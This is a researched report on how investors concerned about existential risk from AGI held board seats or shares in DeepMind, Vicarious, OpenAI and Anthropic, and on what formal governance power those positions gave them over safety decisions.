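# Investors worried about existential risk on the boards of early AGI companies, and what their presence says about safety governance

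## The investors, the companies and what a board seat is

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since the early 2000s, a small group of writers and researchers has argued that AGI could be such a risk because people might lose control of machines that plan better than they do. The argument persuaded a few rich people, and some of them invested in the first companies that set out to build AGI: DeepMind in London, then Vicarious, OpenAI and Anthropic in California. Several of these investors sat on the companies' boards or had a nominee there.

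In this report, a concerned investor is a person or fund that puts money into an AI company and has said that AI poses an existential risk. The term also includes grant-makers whose grants brought a board seat.

### How four investors came to the worry

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, was a founding engineer of Skype. In 2007 or 2008, while he was still there and looking for something to do next, he came across the essays of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about AI at the Singularity Institute, a small Californian nonprofit. Yudkowsky had published about a thousand of them on a blog, and Tallinn built software to put them in order. He then emailed Yudkowsky without an introduction. They met in 2009, and Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu in an April 2026 interview that he was convinced after that meeting.

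Tallinn was persuaded by the idea of recursive self-improvement, which the mathematician I. J. Good had set out in 1965. A program that is good enough at designing programs can improve itself, and the improved version is better at making further improvements, so the gains compound, perhaps faster than people can react. In a conversation published by Effective Altruism (2018), Tallinn described the danger as a laboratory accident that leaves behind a system nobody can turn off. By then he also took seriously a slower scenario, in which machines never understand their own workings well enough to take off suddenly but still displace humans as the best planners on the planet.

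A phone call in May 2011 shows how unusual Tallinn's view was then. He spoke with Holden Karnofsky, who ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who would later lead Anthropic. In the transcript, which Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) edited together, Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits. Both of the others had doubts. Karnofsky thought a very capable AI might work like a map service, which reports a route but does not drive the car. Tallinn replied that connecting a trivial program with a goal to such a system would be enough to make it dangerous. Amodei found the picture of a bomb in need of defusing too vague, and added that the actions people associate with defusing it might set it off.

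Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and of the venture firm Founders Fund, was backing the Singularity Institute by September 2007, when a journalist interviewed him at its second annual summit. In Reason's *Technology Is at the Center*, he said his gift filled a gap, because the benefits were too distant for any company and the work was too unconventional for governments and universities. He rejected the idea that worried people should leave the technology alone, arguing that if the virtuous gave it up, worse people would build it, and that the best course was to "hit the accelerator really hard". Two years later he shared a panel with Yudkowsky and, The New Atlantis reported, said that once he had learned about the Singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

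Thiel was less worried than Tallinn, and he fits the label of concerned investor only loosely and only for the DeepMind years. In a later talk, transcribed in the forum post *What Peter Thiel thinks about AI risk*, he called AI a tail risk (improbable but very bad) and probably the one worrisome area of technology, because nobody had any idea how to make it friendly. He also thought it unlikely to arrive soon. A commenter on the post described him as the institute's top donor throughout its history. He has since turned against the people he funded. In September 2025, according to Gizmodo, he told a closed lecture that the Antichrist of this century would be a Luddite, "someone like Greta or Eliezer". Fortune (2026) describes a published version of the argument in which the Antichrist is a kindly administrator who appeals to existential risk to justify sweeping authority.

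It is harder to establish how Elon Musk came to worry about existential risk from AI. Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, traces Musk's alarm to his experience as an early investor in DeepMind and names the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom as an influence. Kahn gives the same origin for Tallinn's alarm, which is almost certainly wrong, because Tallinn says he became worried in 2009 and met DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in about 2011. Kahn's claim about Musk therefore deserves some caution too.

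Musk gave his account under oath in April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported his story that Google's co-founder Larry Page had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI, and that OpenAI grew out of this quarrel. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he told the court that AI would end up "killing us all" if people seeking profit controlled it, then conceded that xAI, his own AI company, is for-profit. These are a litigant's recollections, and they explain why he helped start OpenAI better than why he first worried about AI.

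Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, came to AI through his adviser Karnofsky, the sceptic of the 2011 call, who later changed his mind. Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, had a fortune to give away, and on an online forum he has credited Karnofsky with leading them to areas, including AI, that other advisers likely wouldn't have mentioned. Their foundation, Good Ventures, and GiveWell started a joint project called Open Philanthropy, which became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and says it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

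Moskovitz also had an early board seat. In August 2012 Good Ventures (2012) announced that its investment arm, a for-profit firm that would donate all its earnings to the foundation, was leading a $15 million round in Vicarious, a start-up modelling its software on the human brain. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) reported that he was joining the board and that Founders Fund had led the previous round. Vicarious later described its mission as creating AGI and listed Musk among its investors. It is unclear whether Moskovitz already feared AGI when he took the seat, but he clearly did by October 2025. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* he called himself "pretty much a short timelines person", meaning someone who expects very powerful AI soon. He said he did not feel "super resolved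 on" the tension between funding safety and funding dangerous capabilities.

### What an investor can hold

The ranking below, from weakest to strongest, covers only formal power, meaning what a company's documents allow a person to do. Practical influence can differ, since a founder may take a friend's advice and ignore a shareholder's. The ranking follows the usual rules in Delaware, where many American start-ups incorporate, and in England, where DeepMind is based, though a company's charter can change many of them. Suppose a lab's executives plan a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, and an investor thinks the result could be dangerous.

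The weakest position is informal access, which means only that the executives take the investor's calls. The investor can warn them, introduce them to safety researchers or threaten to go public. Tallinn, who says he is on good terms with the heads of the top AI companies, told Hsu that he doesn't think he can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

Non-voting shares carry a claim on the company's value but no vote in board elections or other shareholder decisions, although the law often gives their holders a vote on changes that would damage the rights of that class of shares. Owning a billion dollars' worth gives an investor no right to halt a training run. The investor can try to sell in protest, but the buyer will probably be less worried about existential risk.

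Shareholders with voting shares elect directors and approve a few large acts, such as a merger or a change to the charter, but they do not manage the business. At the next election, an investor with 10% of the votes can oppose the directors who allowed the training run, but the model may already be on sale by then. In England, under the standard articles for a private company, shareholders with three quarters of the votes can order the board to take or avoid a specific action without waiting for an election.

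A board observer may attend board meetings and read the board papers but cannot vote. Moskovitz told Stratechery that he holds this position at Anthropic. An observer may learn of a training run before it begins and can object at the meeting. But the right to attend comes from a contract that usually requires confidentiality, so an observer who hears something alarming may not be free to tell the public. Companies also normally keep the power to exclude observers from sensitive discussions.

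A director sits on the board, votes on its decisions, and owes a legal duty to the company or charity, not to whoever appointed them. Investors often negotiate the right to appoint one. The Future of Life Institute's *Jaan Tallinn* biography lists him as a former "investor director" of DeepMind, the English term for such a nominee. Directors can ask for safety test results, put a large training run on the agenda, vote against it, and vote to replace the chief executive. But boards leave most product and research decisions to executives. Unless the board has reserved decisions about large training runs for itself, a director may not get a vote on one until after it has happened.

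An investor veto, or protective provision, is a right in a contract or the company's charter to block listed acts. The list typically includes a sale of the company, a new class of shares that ranks ahead of the old ones, and changes to the charter. For those acts, the veto is stronger than a director's vote because a board majority cannot override it. It does not cover anything else, and the typical list does not include training runs or product launches. An investor could ask for a clause that covers them. Without one, the veto-holder may still have leverage over a training run if the company has to issue a new class of shares to pay for it. Even then, blocking the shares usually takes a majority of the protected class, so a small investor has to win over the others.

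The strongest position is the power to elect or remove a majority of the board. Whoever has it can choose directors likely to stop a training run and to dismiss a chief executive who refuses. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake, elect a set share of the directors. This power is still indirect, because the new directors have to use their own judgement. Staff and funders may also leave. Moskovitz has written that it is very hard to remove someone from power without a smoking gun, citing Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as an example.

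The ranking is not strict. A founder with 60% of the voting shares can usually elect the whole board, which moves voting shares from near the bottom to the top.

### Whom a director serves

Directors everywhere owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before they decide. They also owe a duty of loyalty, which bars them from using the position to benefit themselves or the investor who put them on the board, but whom or what they owe that loyalty to varies.

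In an ordinary company, directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. Delaware directors must pursue the shareholders' long-term value. English directors must promote the success of the company for its members as a whole, with regard to employees, the community and others. These rules leave a worried director some room to act, because an AI disaster would also be bad for business and courts rarely second-guess an informed decision by directors without a conflict of interest. But a training run could be a good bet for shareholders and a bad one for everyone else, since shareholders can lose only what they invested and the damage to outsiders has no such limit. A director who voted against that run purely for the outsiders' sake, at a lasting cost to shareholders, would be on weak legal ground.

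A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe loyalty to the charitable purpose in its founding documents, and a state's attorney general usually enforces that duty. If that purpose is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, a director can vote to give up revenue, or even to close the organisation, and still be fulfilling the duty. But many nonprofit boards choose their own members, and a donor whose nominee leaves has no shares with which to elect another.

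A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose and, in Delaware, with the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. This allows a director to refuse a profitable launch because it endangers the public, but it does not require the board to do so, and only shareholders above a minimum holding can sue over how the board balances these interests. Tallinn objected to mixed aims of this sort in 2018, when he told his Effective Altruism interviewer that he supported nonprofits almost exclusively because anyone with two optimisation targets is not going to be great on either. Three years later he led the first investment round of Anthropic, a public benefit corporation.

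He did not join its board. He told Hsu that he turned down a seat because he saw a conflict of interest with his work at places like the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that in 2023 called for a six-month pause in frontier AI development. Campaigning for a pause while owing loyalty to one of the companies it would bind would have put him in an awkward position in both roles.

### Dilution, and one vote in five

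AI labs raise money repeatedly because their costs come years before their revenue. Moskovitz recalled seeing many funding rounds while on the board of Vicarious, "a pure lab for most of its life". Each round creates new shares, and an investor who buys none of them ends up owning a smaller percentage of the company, which is called dilution.

Take an investor who owns 10% of a young lab. In each of the next six rounds the lab issues new stock amounting to 15% of the enlarged company, so the existing holders together keep 85% of it. The stake goes from 10% to 8.5%, then 7.2%, 6.1%, 5.2%, 4.4% and finally 3.8%:

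10% × 0.85⁶ ≈ 3.8%

(If the new stock were 15% of the old total, the stake would be divided by 1.15 each time, and the investor would finish with 4.3%.) Dilution need not hurt the investor financially. If the company's value rises from $50 million to $50 billion along the way, the stake grows from $5 million to about $1.9 billion, but the investor's voting weight falls to little more than a third of what it was.

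Some investors have the right to buy enough shares in later rounds to keep their percentage. In a round that values the lab at $10 billion, an investor with 10% might have to buy a tenth of the new shares, for $150 million. Few individuals can do that repeatedly. Contracts often tie a board seat or a veto to a minimum holding, so dilution can end those rights, and a stock market listing usually ends them anyway.

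Each director has one vote, however few shares their investor holds, but a board of five needs three votes to decide anything. A single director who is worried about a training run can insist on seeing the risk assessment, ask for outside experts, and have a dissent recorded in the minutes, where a court or journalist may later find it. In Delaware, a board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing, so one director can force a meeting by refusing. These steps take up executives' time and make them give reasons, but the other four directors can still approve the run.

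The fifth vote settles the matter only when the other four split two against two. If each of them supports the run with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of such a split is

6 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)²

If the colleagues are truly undecided (*p* = 0.5), that probability is 37.5%. If each leans nine to one in favour, it is just under 5%. Assuming that they vote independently is also generous, because founders and their allies tend to vote together. To stop something, a lone director has to persuade two colleagues, and the arguments and information that the seat provides matter more for that than the vote does.

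### The cases in order

- 2010–2014, DeepMind: Founders Fund, Tallinn and Musk invest, Tallinn serves as an investor director, and Google buys the company.
- 2012, Vicarious: Good Ventures leads a $15 million round and Moskovitz joins the board.
- 2015–2018, OpenAI: Musk is the main early funder of the nonprofit and co-chairs its board until he leaves.
- 2017–2021, OpenAI: Open Philanthropy makes a $30 million grant and Karnofsky takes a board seat.
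- 2021 onwards, Anthropic: Tallinn leads the first round and declines a seat; Moskovitz invests and is later a board observer.
- November 2023, OpenAI: the nonprofit's board dismisses Altman, who is back within a week.
- 2023 onwards, Anthropic: the Long-Term Benefit Trust gains the power to elect directors.

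## DeepMind: investors on the board, the sale to Google and the oversight that followed

DeepMind was the earliest of these companies, and by the end of 2011 Tallinn was one of its five directors. Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and games designer who had retrained as a neuroscientist, started it in London in 2010 with Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher from New Zealand, and Mustafa Suleyman. The founders already knew that AGI could be dangerous. In a 2009 lecture, Legg predicted superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, by about 2030, and warned that people might not be able to control it. When a listener asked how anyone would stop such a machine, Legg giggled and repeated the question. In Ferriss's interview *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*, Mallaby traces the company's founding to that lecture.

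### How the founders reached Thiel

In August 2010 Hassabis flew to San Francisco for the Singularity Summit, the annual conference of Yudkowsky's institute. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him hesitating on stage before saying he was there to talk about building AGI. The New York Times reported in 2023 that Yudkowsky introduced the founders to Thiel. According to Mallaby's talk for the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Hassabis first talked to Thiel, a strong chess player, about the balance between the bishop and the knight. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, and Hassabis pitched his company there.

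Thiel's firm, Founders Fund, put in about $2 million. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2011), which lists every shareholder as of 23 September that year, shows that the Founders Fund vehicles held 2,471,998 of 6,383,752 shares, or 38.7%. Mallaby says the money bought half the company, but he may be counting the whole first round, in which others also bought shares. He calls the sum derisory for such a stake and thinks Hassabis had no alternative, because nobody else would back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

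At Founders Fund, Luke Nosek pushed for the deal. He had worked with Thiel at PayPal and championed the firm's investment in Musk's SpaceX. Thiel was interested but kept his distance. The other partners disliked the idea of a company in London, and Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis refused, and Nosek offered to fly to London for the board meetings. The firm let a partner with enough conviction invest despite the others' doubts, which helped Nosek. Thiel did not want partners to choose investments by vote because he thought voting would weed out the strange companies that make most of the money in venture capital.

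Thiel also thought that sitting on boards was a poor use of a partner's time, so the fund's seat went to Nosek, whom Mallaby describes as an enthusiast who came back from each meeting "buzzing with excitement". Mallaby says both men were drawn by an unfashionable idea and a founder who would never quit, which are ordinary reasons for venture capitalists to invest. Thiel had been giving money to an institute focused on the dangers of AI, but it would be an exaggeration to call the investment an attempt to make AI safer.

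### Who sat on the board

British companies have to register their directors, so the dates are public. This is the board as given in Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED*, leaving out a solicitor who held the post for the first few weeks while the company was being set up:

| Period | Founders | Other directors |
|---|---|---|
| 7 December 2010 to 23 February 2011 | Hassabis | None |
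| 23 February to 23 December 2011 | Hassabis | Nosek, David Gammon |
| 23 December 2011 to 11 June 2013 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn |
| 11 June 2013 to 24 January 2014 | Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman | Nosek, Tallinn, Bart Swanson |
| From 24 January 2014 | None | Daniel Brunton, Graham Law, Kenneth Yi |

Gammon was a British financier whom Hassabis courted before meeting Thiel. Gammon told Mallaby that AGI had "a deeply religious aspect" and amounted to finding God's algorithm. The register lists Swanson as an American executive living in Britain.

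DeepMind has somewhat overstated its founders' position on this board. A spokesperson told Business Insider, in a story Pulse republished as *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, that Nosek represented Founders Fund and that the founders "always held a board majority". According to the register, they held a majority only for the eighteen months from December 2011. For most of 2011 Hassabis was the only founder among three directors, and Nosek and Gammon could have outvoted him. From June 2013 the founders had three of the six seats. They may still have been able to outvote the other directors, because the standard articles for an English private company give the chair a casting vote when the board is tied, and a company can also give some directors extra votes.

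When the board had five members, Tallinn and Nosek would have lost any vote on which the founders agreed. When it had six, Tallinn, Nosek and Swanson could have produced a tie, and a tied motion fails unless someone has a casting vote. So for the last seven months the three outsiders might have been able to block a motion if they all opposed it.

### Tallinn's stake

Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds (series B and C) and ended up with about 1% of the company. Histories of AI often imply that he and Thiel funded DeepMind together from the start, but Tallinn has said that he did not take part in the first round (series A).

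The filings fit his account. He is not on the list of shareholders in September 2011, after the first round. He became a director on 23 December 2011, and Companies House records an issue of new shares five days later, with more in January and February 2012.

DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares by the time of the sale, according to its *Annual Return* (2014). The table below compares Tallinn's holding with those of the better-known shareholders. The last column gives each shareholder's proportional share of $650 million, Mallaby's figure for the price, and ignores share options and any right investors had to be paid first.

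| Holder | Shares | Percentage | Share of $650 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $178 million |
| Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $136 million |
| Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $34 million |
| Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $29 million |
| Musk's trust | 505,051 | 3.1% | $20 million |
| Tallinn's fund | about 164,000 | about 1% | $6.5 million |

(Business Insider's story opens by claiming that Founders Fund owned more than all three founders. It owned more than any one of them, but together they had 5,039,683 shares, or 30.7%.)

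Founders Fund's stake had fallen from 38.7% to 27.4%, even though the firm had bought about two million more shares since 2011. If it had bought none, dilution would have reduced its stake to 15%, assuming DeepMind never split its shares.

Tallinn could not have stopped the sale with 1%. Although a buyer who wants all of an English private company has to acquire every share, the articles of a company with venture investors usually contain a "drag-along" clause, which lets holders of a large enough majority force the others to sell on the same terms. Company law also lets a bidder who has secured 90% of the shares compulsorily buy the rest.

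Changing a company's articles takes 75% of the votes cast, so a shareholder with more than a quarter can prevent it. DeepMind's *Annual Return* (2012) gives each ordinary share one vote. If the investors' shares carried votes on the same basis, Founders Fund, by contrast, could have blocked a change on its own. Companies House filings from December 2013 and January 2014 record several changes to share rights and the articles, of the kind lawyers often make to prepare a company for sale. The changes passed, so Founders Fund probably supported the sale or at least did not resist it.

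Tallinn's seat is odd because an investor with 1% can rarely demand one. Musk never became a director, though his trust had three times as many shares as Tallinn's fund. Either the investors in the second round had a joint right to appoint a director and chose Tallinn, or the founders wanted him there. Both explanations suggest that he had the seat because people valued his judgement, which would make his practical influence larger than his shareholding implies, though it is very hard to tell by how much.

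### What the investor directors did about safety

There is no public record of Tallinn or Nosek using a director's powers on a question of safety. Neither man is known to have voted against a project, asked for a safety review, or made his investment conditional on one. The board's minutes are not public, since British companies do not have to file them.

The absence means less in Tallinn's case than in Nosek's. Tallinn had been warning people about AGI for two years before he joined, and it would be strange if he never mentioned it in two years of meetings. The board also had little to vote on, because DeepMind was a small research company without a product, and nothing it was building before 2014 could have endangered the public. The useful things a worried director could do in those years were to talk to the founders and help them find safety researchers to hire, and a register of directors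 would not show either.

There isn't much reason to assume even that of Nosek. Mallaby's stories about him concern his energy, his loyalty to Hassabis and his fights with his partners over money. The closest he came to an exception was helping Musk try to buy the company to keep it from Google, as Walter Isaacson recounts in *Elon Musk* (2023). Musk was at least partly worried about who would control AGI, but Nosek, as a director and investor, had an obvious commercial reason to want a second bidder.

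The better-documented pressure for safeguards came from the founders. *Book review*, an online review of Mallaby's biography, reports that Suleyman was the keenest of DeepMind's leaders to get Google to agree to an ethics and safety board. Tallinn may have encouraged him, but nobody has said so publicly.

### Why DeepMind sold

The usual explanation is that DeepMind was running short of money. There is something to it, but the company was not close to failing.

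Founders Fund grew more reluctant as the rounds got larger. In the first round, one partner's enthusiasm was enough to secure $2 million. By the second and third, the other partners wanted to know what the product would be. Hassabis found the question exasperating because he thought AGI would transform or replace every product. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Thiel refused in late 2012 to invest more because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream. The reviewer reasonably finds the second reason bizarre for 2012. Nosek kept promising Hassabis that the firm would lead the next round, but at the last minute it declined to lead series C, though it did put in some money.

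That left Hassabis looking for investors when he wanted to be doing science, but he found some. DeepMind's *Unaudited Abbreviated Accounts* (2014) show £31,986,975 in cash on 31 December 2013, less than four weeks before the sale. The share premium, which is what shareholders have paid for their shares above face value, rose from £16.7 million to £41.4 million during 2013, according to the same accounts. So the company had raised nearly £25 million in a year when its best-known backer was losing interest.

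The difference between the money DeepMind had raised and the £32 million it held before the sale suggests that it had used only about £9 million since its founding, setting aside tax credits, income and unpaid bills. At that pace, the cash would have lasted for years, but Hassabis intended to spend faster. In 2015, under Google, DeepMind lost £54.3 million, of which £44.3 million went on payroll and related costs. Its £32 million would have covered about seven months of losses at that rate. DeepMind sold because it could not see how to pay for the company it wanted to become, and it most lacked computing power.

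Computing power also determined who bought DeepMind. Facebook offered more money than Google. According to Mallaby, Hassabis had dinner with Mark Zuckerberg mainly to hurry Google along, and tested him by bringing up other technologies. Zuckerberg was as excited by augmented reality and 3D printing as he had been by AI, so Hassabis concluded that he did not understand what AGI would mean. Musk's bid failed because he did not have the computers. Google had them, and its co-founder Larry Page, whose father had worked on AI as an academic, took the goal of AGI seriously. Hassabis was still unenthusiastic about giving up control.

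Whether DeepMind had to sell is debatable. The reviewer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic later raised enough to stay independent, which shows it was possible, though difficult. But they did so after DeepMind's results had made investors much easier to persuade. In 2013 an independent DeepMind would have needed a backer willing to spend tens of millions of pounds a year on research with no product in sight. Founders Fund, which had looked at the company more closely than anyone, did not want to lead a round.

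The sale removed the investors from the board. All six directors resigned on Friday 24 January 2014. The following Monday, Google confirmed the purchase without giving a price, and press reports put it at between $400 million and $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014). Mallaby later put it at £400 million, or about $650 million. Of the three directors appointed that Friday, one gave an address at Google's headquarters in California, another gave one in Dublin, where Google has its European headquarters, and the third was a London solicitor.

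The founders lost their board seats along with the investors. Hassabis still ran DeepMind, but as an executive of a subsidiary, not a director of the company he had founded. He and his colleagues had no vote to restrain Google, so they had to rely on whatever protections they had written into the terms of the sale and on the threat of leaving.

### The ethics board

Hodson reported in 2019, in The Economist's magazine 1843, that Google and DeepMind had signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the acquisition. According to 9to5Google's summary of his findings, the agreement was meant to stop Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property unilaterally, and it put any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created", under the sole control of an ethics board. The names of the board's members were secret.

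On paper, this right was far stronger than any that DeepMind's investors had held. Unlike the usual investor veto, it covered the technology itself, which people worried about existential risk care about most. But it had two weaknesses that were visible from the start.

The first was the trigger, because a right over AGI begins only when AGI exists, and people disagree about what would count. Until somebody with authority declared that DeepMind had built AGI, the board had no say over the systems that might lead to it, or over how fast Google put them on the market. A company could avoid convening the board by not calling its systems AGI.

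Enforcement was the other difficulty. After 24 January 2014 Google owned DeepMind and had replaced its directors, so if Google broke its agreement with DeepMind, directors whom Google could dismiss would have to decide whether to sue. A contract can avoid this problem by giving the founders or an outside trustee a personal right to enforce it. If this agreement contained such a right, nobody is known to have used it.

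### The meeting at SpaceX

In 2015 the safety board met at SpaceX, where DeepMind's leaders explained their plans to the people who were supposed to help oversee them. Musk hosted, and the guests included Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn. Page and Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, also attended with Hassabis, according to Isaacson's biography of Musk.

By the end of that year, Musk and Hoffman were among the backers of OpenAI, a new laboratory set up to compete with Google. In Mallaby's view, as quoted in the review, DeepMind had included the two in the meeting "in good faith", and they then used what they heard "to double-cross" Hassabis. Hassabis was angry, partly because he had hoped that the best researchers would work together on a single project, in seclusion and without rivals, so that nobody would have to cut corners to finish first. A second well-funded laboratory made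 that impossible.

One of Musk's aides told Isaacson that Musk left thinking the board was a sham, and that the people from Google had no intention of limiting their own power. Both accounts come from people with a grievance, but they could both be true. Musk might have used a confidential briefing to help start a competitor because he did not believe the briefing would lead to real oversight.

There is no record of the group meeting again. It failed partly because of how DeepMind and Google had chosen its members. To be credible, an outside overseer of AGI had to understand the subject and be important enough for Google to listen to. In 2015 most people who met that description were rich technologists who might want to build AGI themselves. As directors, they would have had a duty of loyalty that barred them from using DeepMind's plans to help a competitor, but members of an ethics board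 have no such duty unless they sign an agreement that creates one.

The agreement seems to have remained in force after the meeting, since four years later Hodson still described a board with sole control over any future AGI. A board in that position has a great deal of formal power but no practical influence.

### Project Mario

The founders then tried to change the company's structure. Google had reorganised in 2015 under a new parent, Alphabet, which ran some of Google's more speculative ventures as separate companies. DeepMind's leaders wanted a similar separation with much stronger protections, and they proposed a governing board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. *The Infinity Machine* (Mallaby, 2026) describes this effort, which was called Project Mario.

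Nine members need five votes to decide anything. If DeepMind's three and Alphabet's three each voted as a bloc, the side that won over two of the three independents would prevail. Suppose each independent sides with DeepMind with probability *q*, without regard to how the others vote. The chance that DeepMind wins is then

*q*² × (3 − 2*q*)

With neutral independents (*q* = 0.5), each side wins half the votes. If each independent sides with DeepMind 70% of the time, DeepMind wins 78% of the votes, and at 30% it wins 22%. The results would therefore depend almost entirely on who picked the independents and who could remove them. Even so, the plan would have been a large gain for the founders, who had held no seats on DeepMind's legal board since 2014.

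It would not have given them the money. Mallaby estimates that Google put close to $10 billion into DeepMind's research in the decade after the purchase. If the nine had voted to hold back a system, Alphabet could have responded by cutting the next year's budget. To be safe from that, DeepMind would have needed a guaranteed income or another source of funds, and it had sold to Google because such funding was hard to find.

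The negotiations went on for years. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had called them off and that Hassabis had told his staff in April. According to the newspaper, the founders had considered a legal form used by nonprofit groups, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build. In 2014 they had wanted outsiders to be able to overrule Google, but they ended up with review by an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives.

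The Wall Street Journal's sources said that a separation made no financial sense for Alphabet after all it had spent. Google had paid about $650 million for DeepMind, was covering its losses and had supplied the computing power for which Hassabis chose Google. It had also let DeepMind stay in London, although it would have preferred a move. Alphabet's directors would have found it awkward to explain to shareholders why the company should keep paying almost all the bills for a laboratory in which it controlled three votes out of nine.

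Another objection, in principle, was that nine unelected people would have been in charge of a technology that might affect everyone. It isn't obvious that they would have been more accountable than a listed company, which at least answers to regulators, courts and shareholders. The founders could reply that none of those had the power to stop Google from building a dangerous system.

Changes at the top of Google made agreement less likely. According to the review of Mallaby's book, Page and his co-founder Sergey Brin understood where AI was heading better than Sundar Pichai, who became Google's chief executive in 2015. But they had stepped back from running the company. The review describes considerable tension between Hassabis and Pichai around 2017. DeepMind's founders had sold the company to Page, who shared their belief in AGI, but then had to negotiate its independence with Pichai,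 who was focused on nearer-term matters. AI was also becoming more valuable to Google every year, so Google had more and more to lose by letting DeepMind go.

Judging by his conduct, Hassabis seems to have concluded that his own position inside Google would offer more protection than any charter he could get Google to sign. He stayed after the talks collapsed. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he told Mallaby that this was war, and in 2023 he took charge of Google DeepMind, a merger of his laboratory with Google's other main AI group. The merger brought him closer to the company he had spent years trying to separate from and put him in charge of far more of its AI.

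A position of that kind has advantages over a contract. Its holder can deal with dangers that nobody foresaw when the contract was drafted, and does not have to prove in court that a system counts as AGI. But the position lasts only as long as the employer wants it to, and it cannot be handed on to a successor who cares less. Such influence ends easily. Suleyman, who had pressed hardest for outside oversight, left DeepMind for a post at Google in 2019 and left Google in 2022.

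According to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026 and became its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took over and reports to Pichai. Hassabis told staff that AGI felt close and that he wanted the time and space "to focus on the big picture".

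## Elon Musk: from investor in AI companies to co-chair of OpenAI

Musk's 3% stake in DeepMind was a small purchase for someone who ran both SpaceX and Tesla. According to Isaacson's biography, Musk met Hassabis in 2012 and told him that he was building rockets so that humanity could survive a disaster on Earth. Hassabis suggested adding AI to the list of disasters. Musk said nothing for almost a minute, and he later invested $5 million in DeepMind. That amount is consistent with his trust's holding in the 2014 list of shareholders, at $9.90 a share. In Isaacson's account, Musk began to worry about AI just before he invested, whereas in Kahn's, the worry grew out of the investment.

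### Paying to watch

Musk has repeatedly said that he didn't invest in AI companies for a financial return. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Open AI*, he puts the word "investment" in quotation marks and says he wanted to understand AI better and "keep an eye on it". Fortune (2017) gives the same explanation. He said much the same about Vicarious on CNBC in June 2014. BGR's *Elon Musk* noted that he also named it then as practically the only company he backed apart from SpaceX, Tesla and SolarCity.

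There is decent reason to believe him. OpenAI was still eighteen months away, so he had no AI laboratory of his own to promote, and the sums were trivial for him. (The DeepMind stake made money anyway, roughly quadrupling in value by the sale.)

It is less clear what Musk learned by investing. English law entitles a shareholder of that size to the annual accounts and a vote at general meetings, neither of which reveals much about research. Without a board seat, he probably learned about DeepMind's progress by talking to Hassabis, who might have talked to him even if he hadn't invested $5 million. What he heard alarmed him, and in November 2014 he posted a comment on the website Edge warning that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was moving. In the comment, which soon disappeared, he said there was a risk of something seriously dangerous happening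 within five years, or ten at most.

By then Musk had learned that an investor who wants to watch over a company may have little power to influence it. His 3% stake in DeepMind could not block Google's purchase, and his and Nosek's rival bid in late 2013 failed. Isaacson describes the two of them leaving a party in Los Angeles to talk to Hassabis on Skype for an hour from an upstairs closet. Musk told Hassabis that Larry Page should not control the future of AI.

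### Vicarious

Musk's other small stake was in Vicarious, which had as many investors concerned about existential risk as DeepMind did. He joined its $40 million round in 2014, alongside Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher. Founders Fund and Good Ventures had already invested. Moskovitz had gained a board seat through the earlier round, but Musk is not known to have had one. Vicarious was a flexible purpose corporation, a Californian legal form that lets directors pursue a stated purpose besides profit.

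None of this mattered for safety, because Vicarious never came close to AGI. In 2013 it announced that its software could read the distorted letters websites use to keep out bots, and it later moved on to software for robot arms. In April 2022 Intrinsic, a robotics company owned by Alphabet, bought it for about $100 million, less than it had raised. Some of its researchers went to DeepMind. Vicarious's directors never had to choose between safety and anything else, so Moskovitz's years on the board are almost no evidence of how he would have chosen.

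### A laboratory other than Google's

In the autumn of 2014, Musk told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and compared building it to summoning a demon. CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk that Tallinn had co-founded, reported the speech and mentioned that Musk had recently joined its advisory board. In January 2015 he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on making AI safe.

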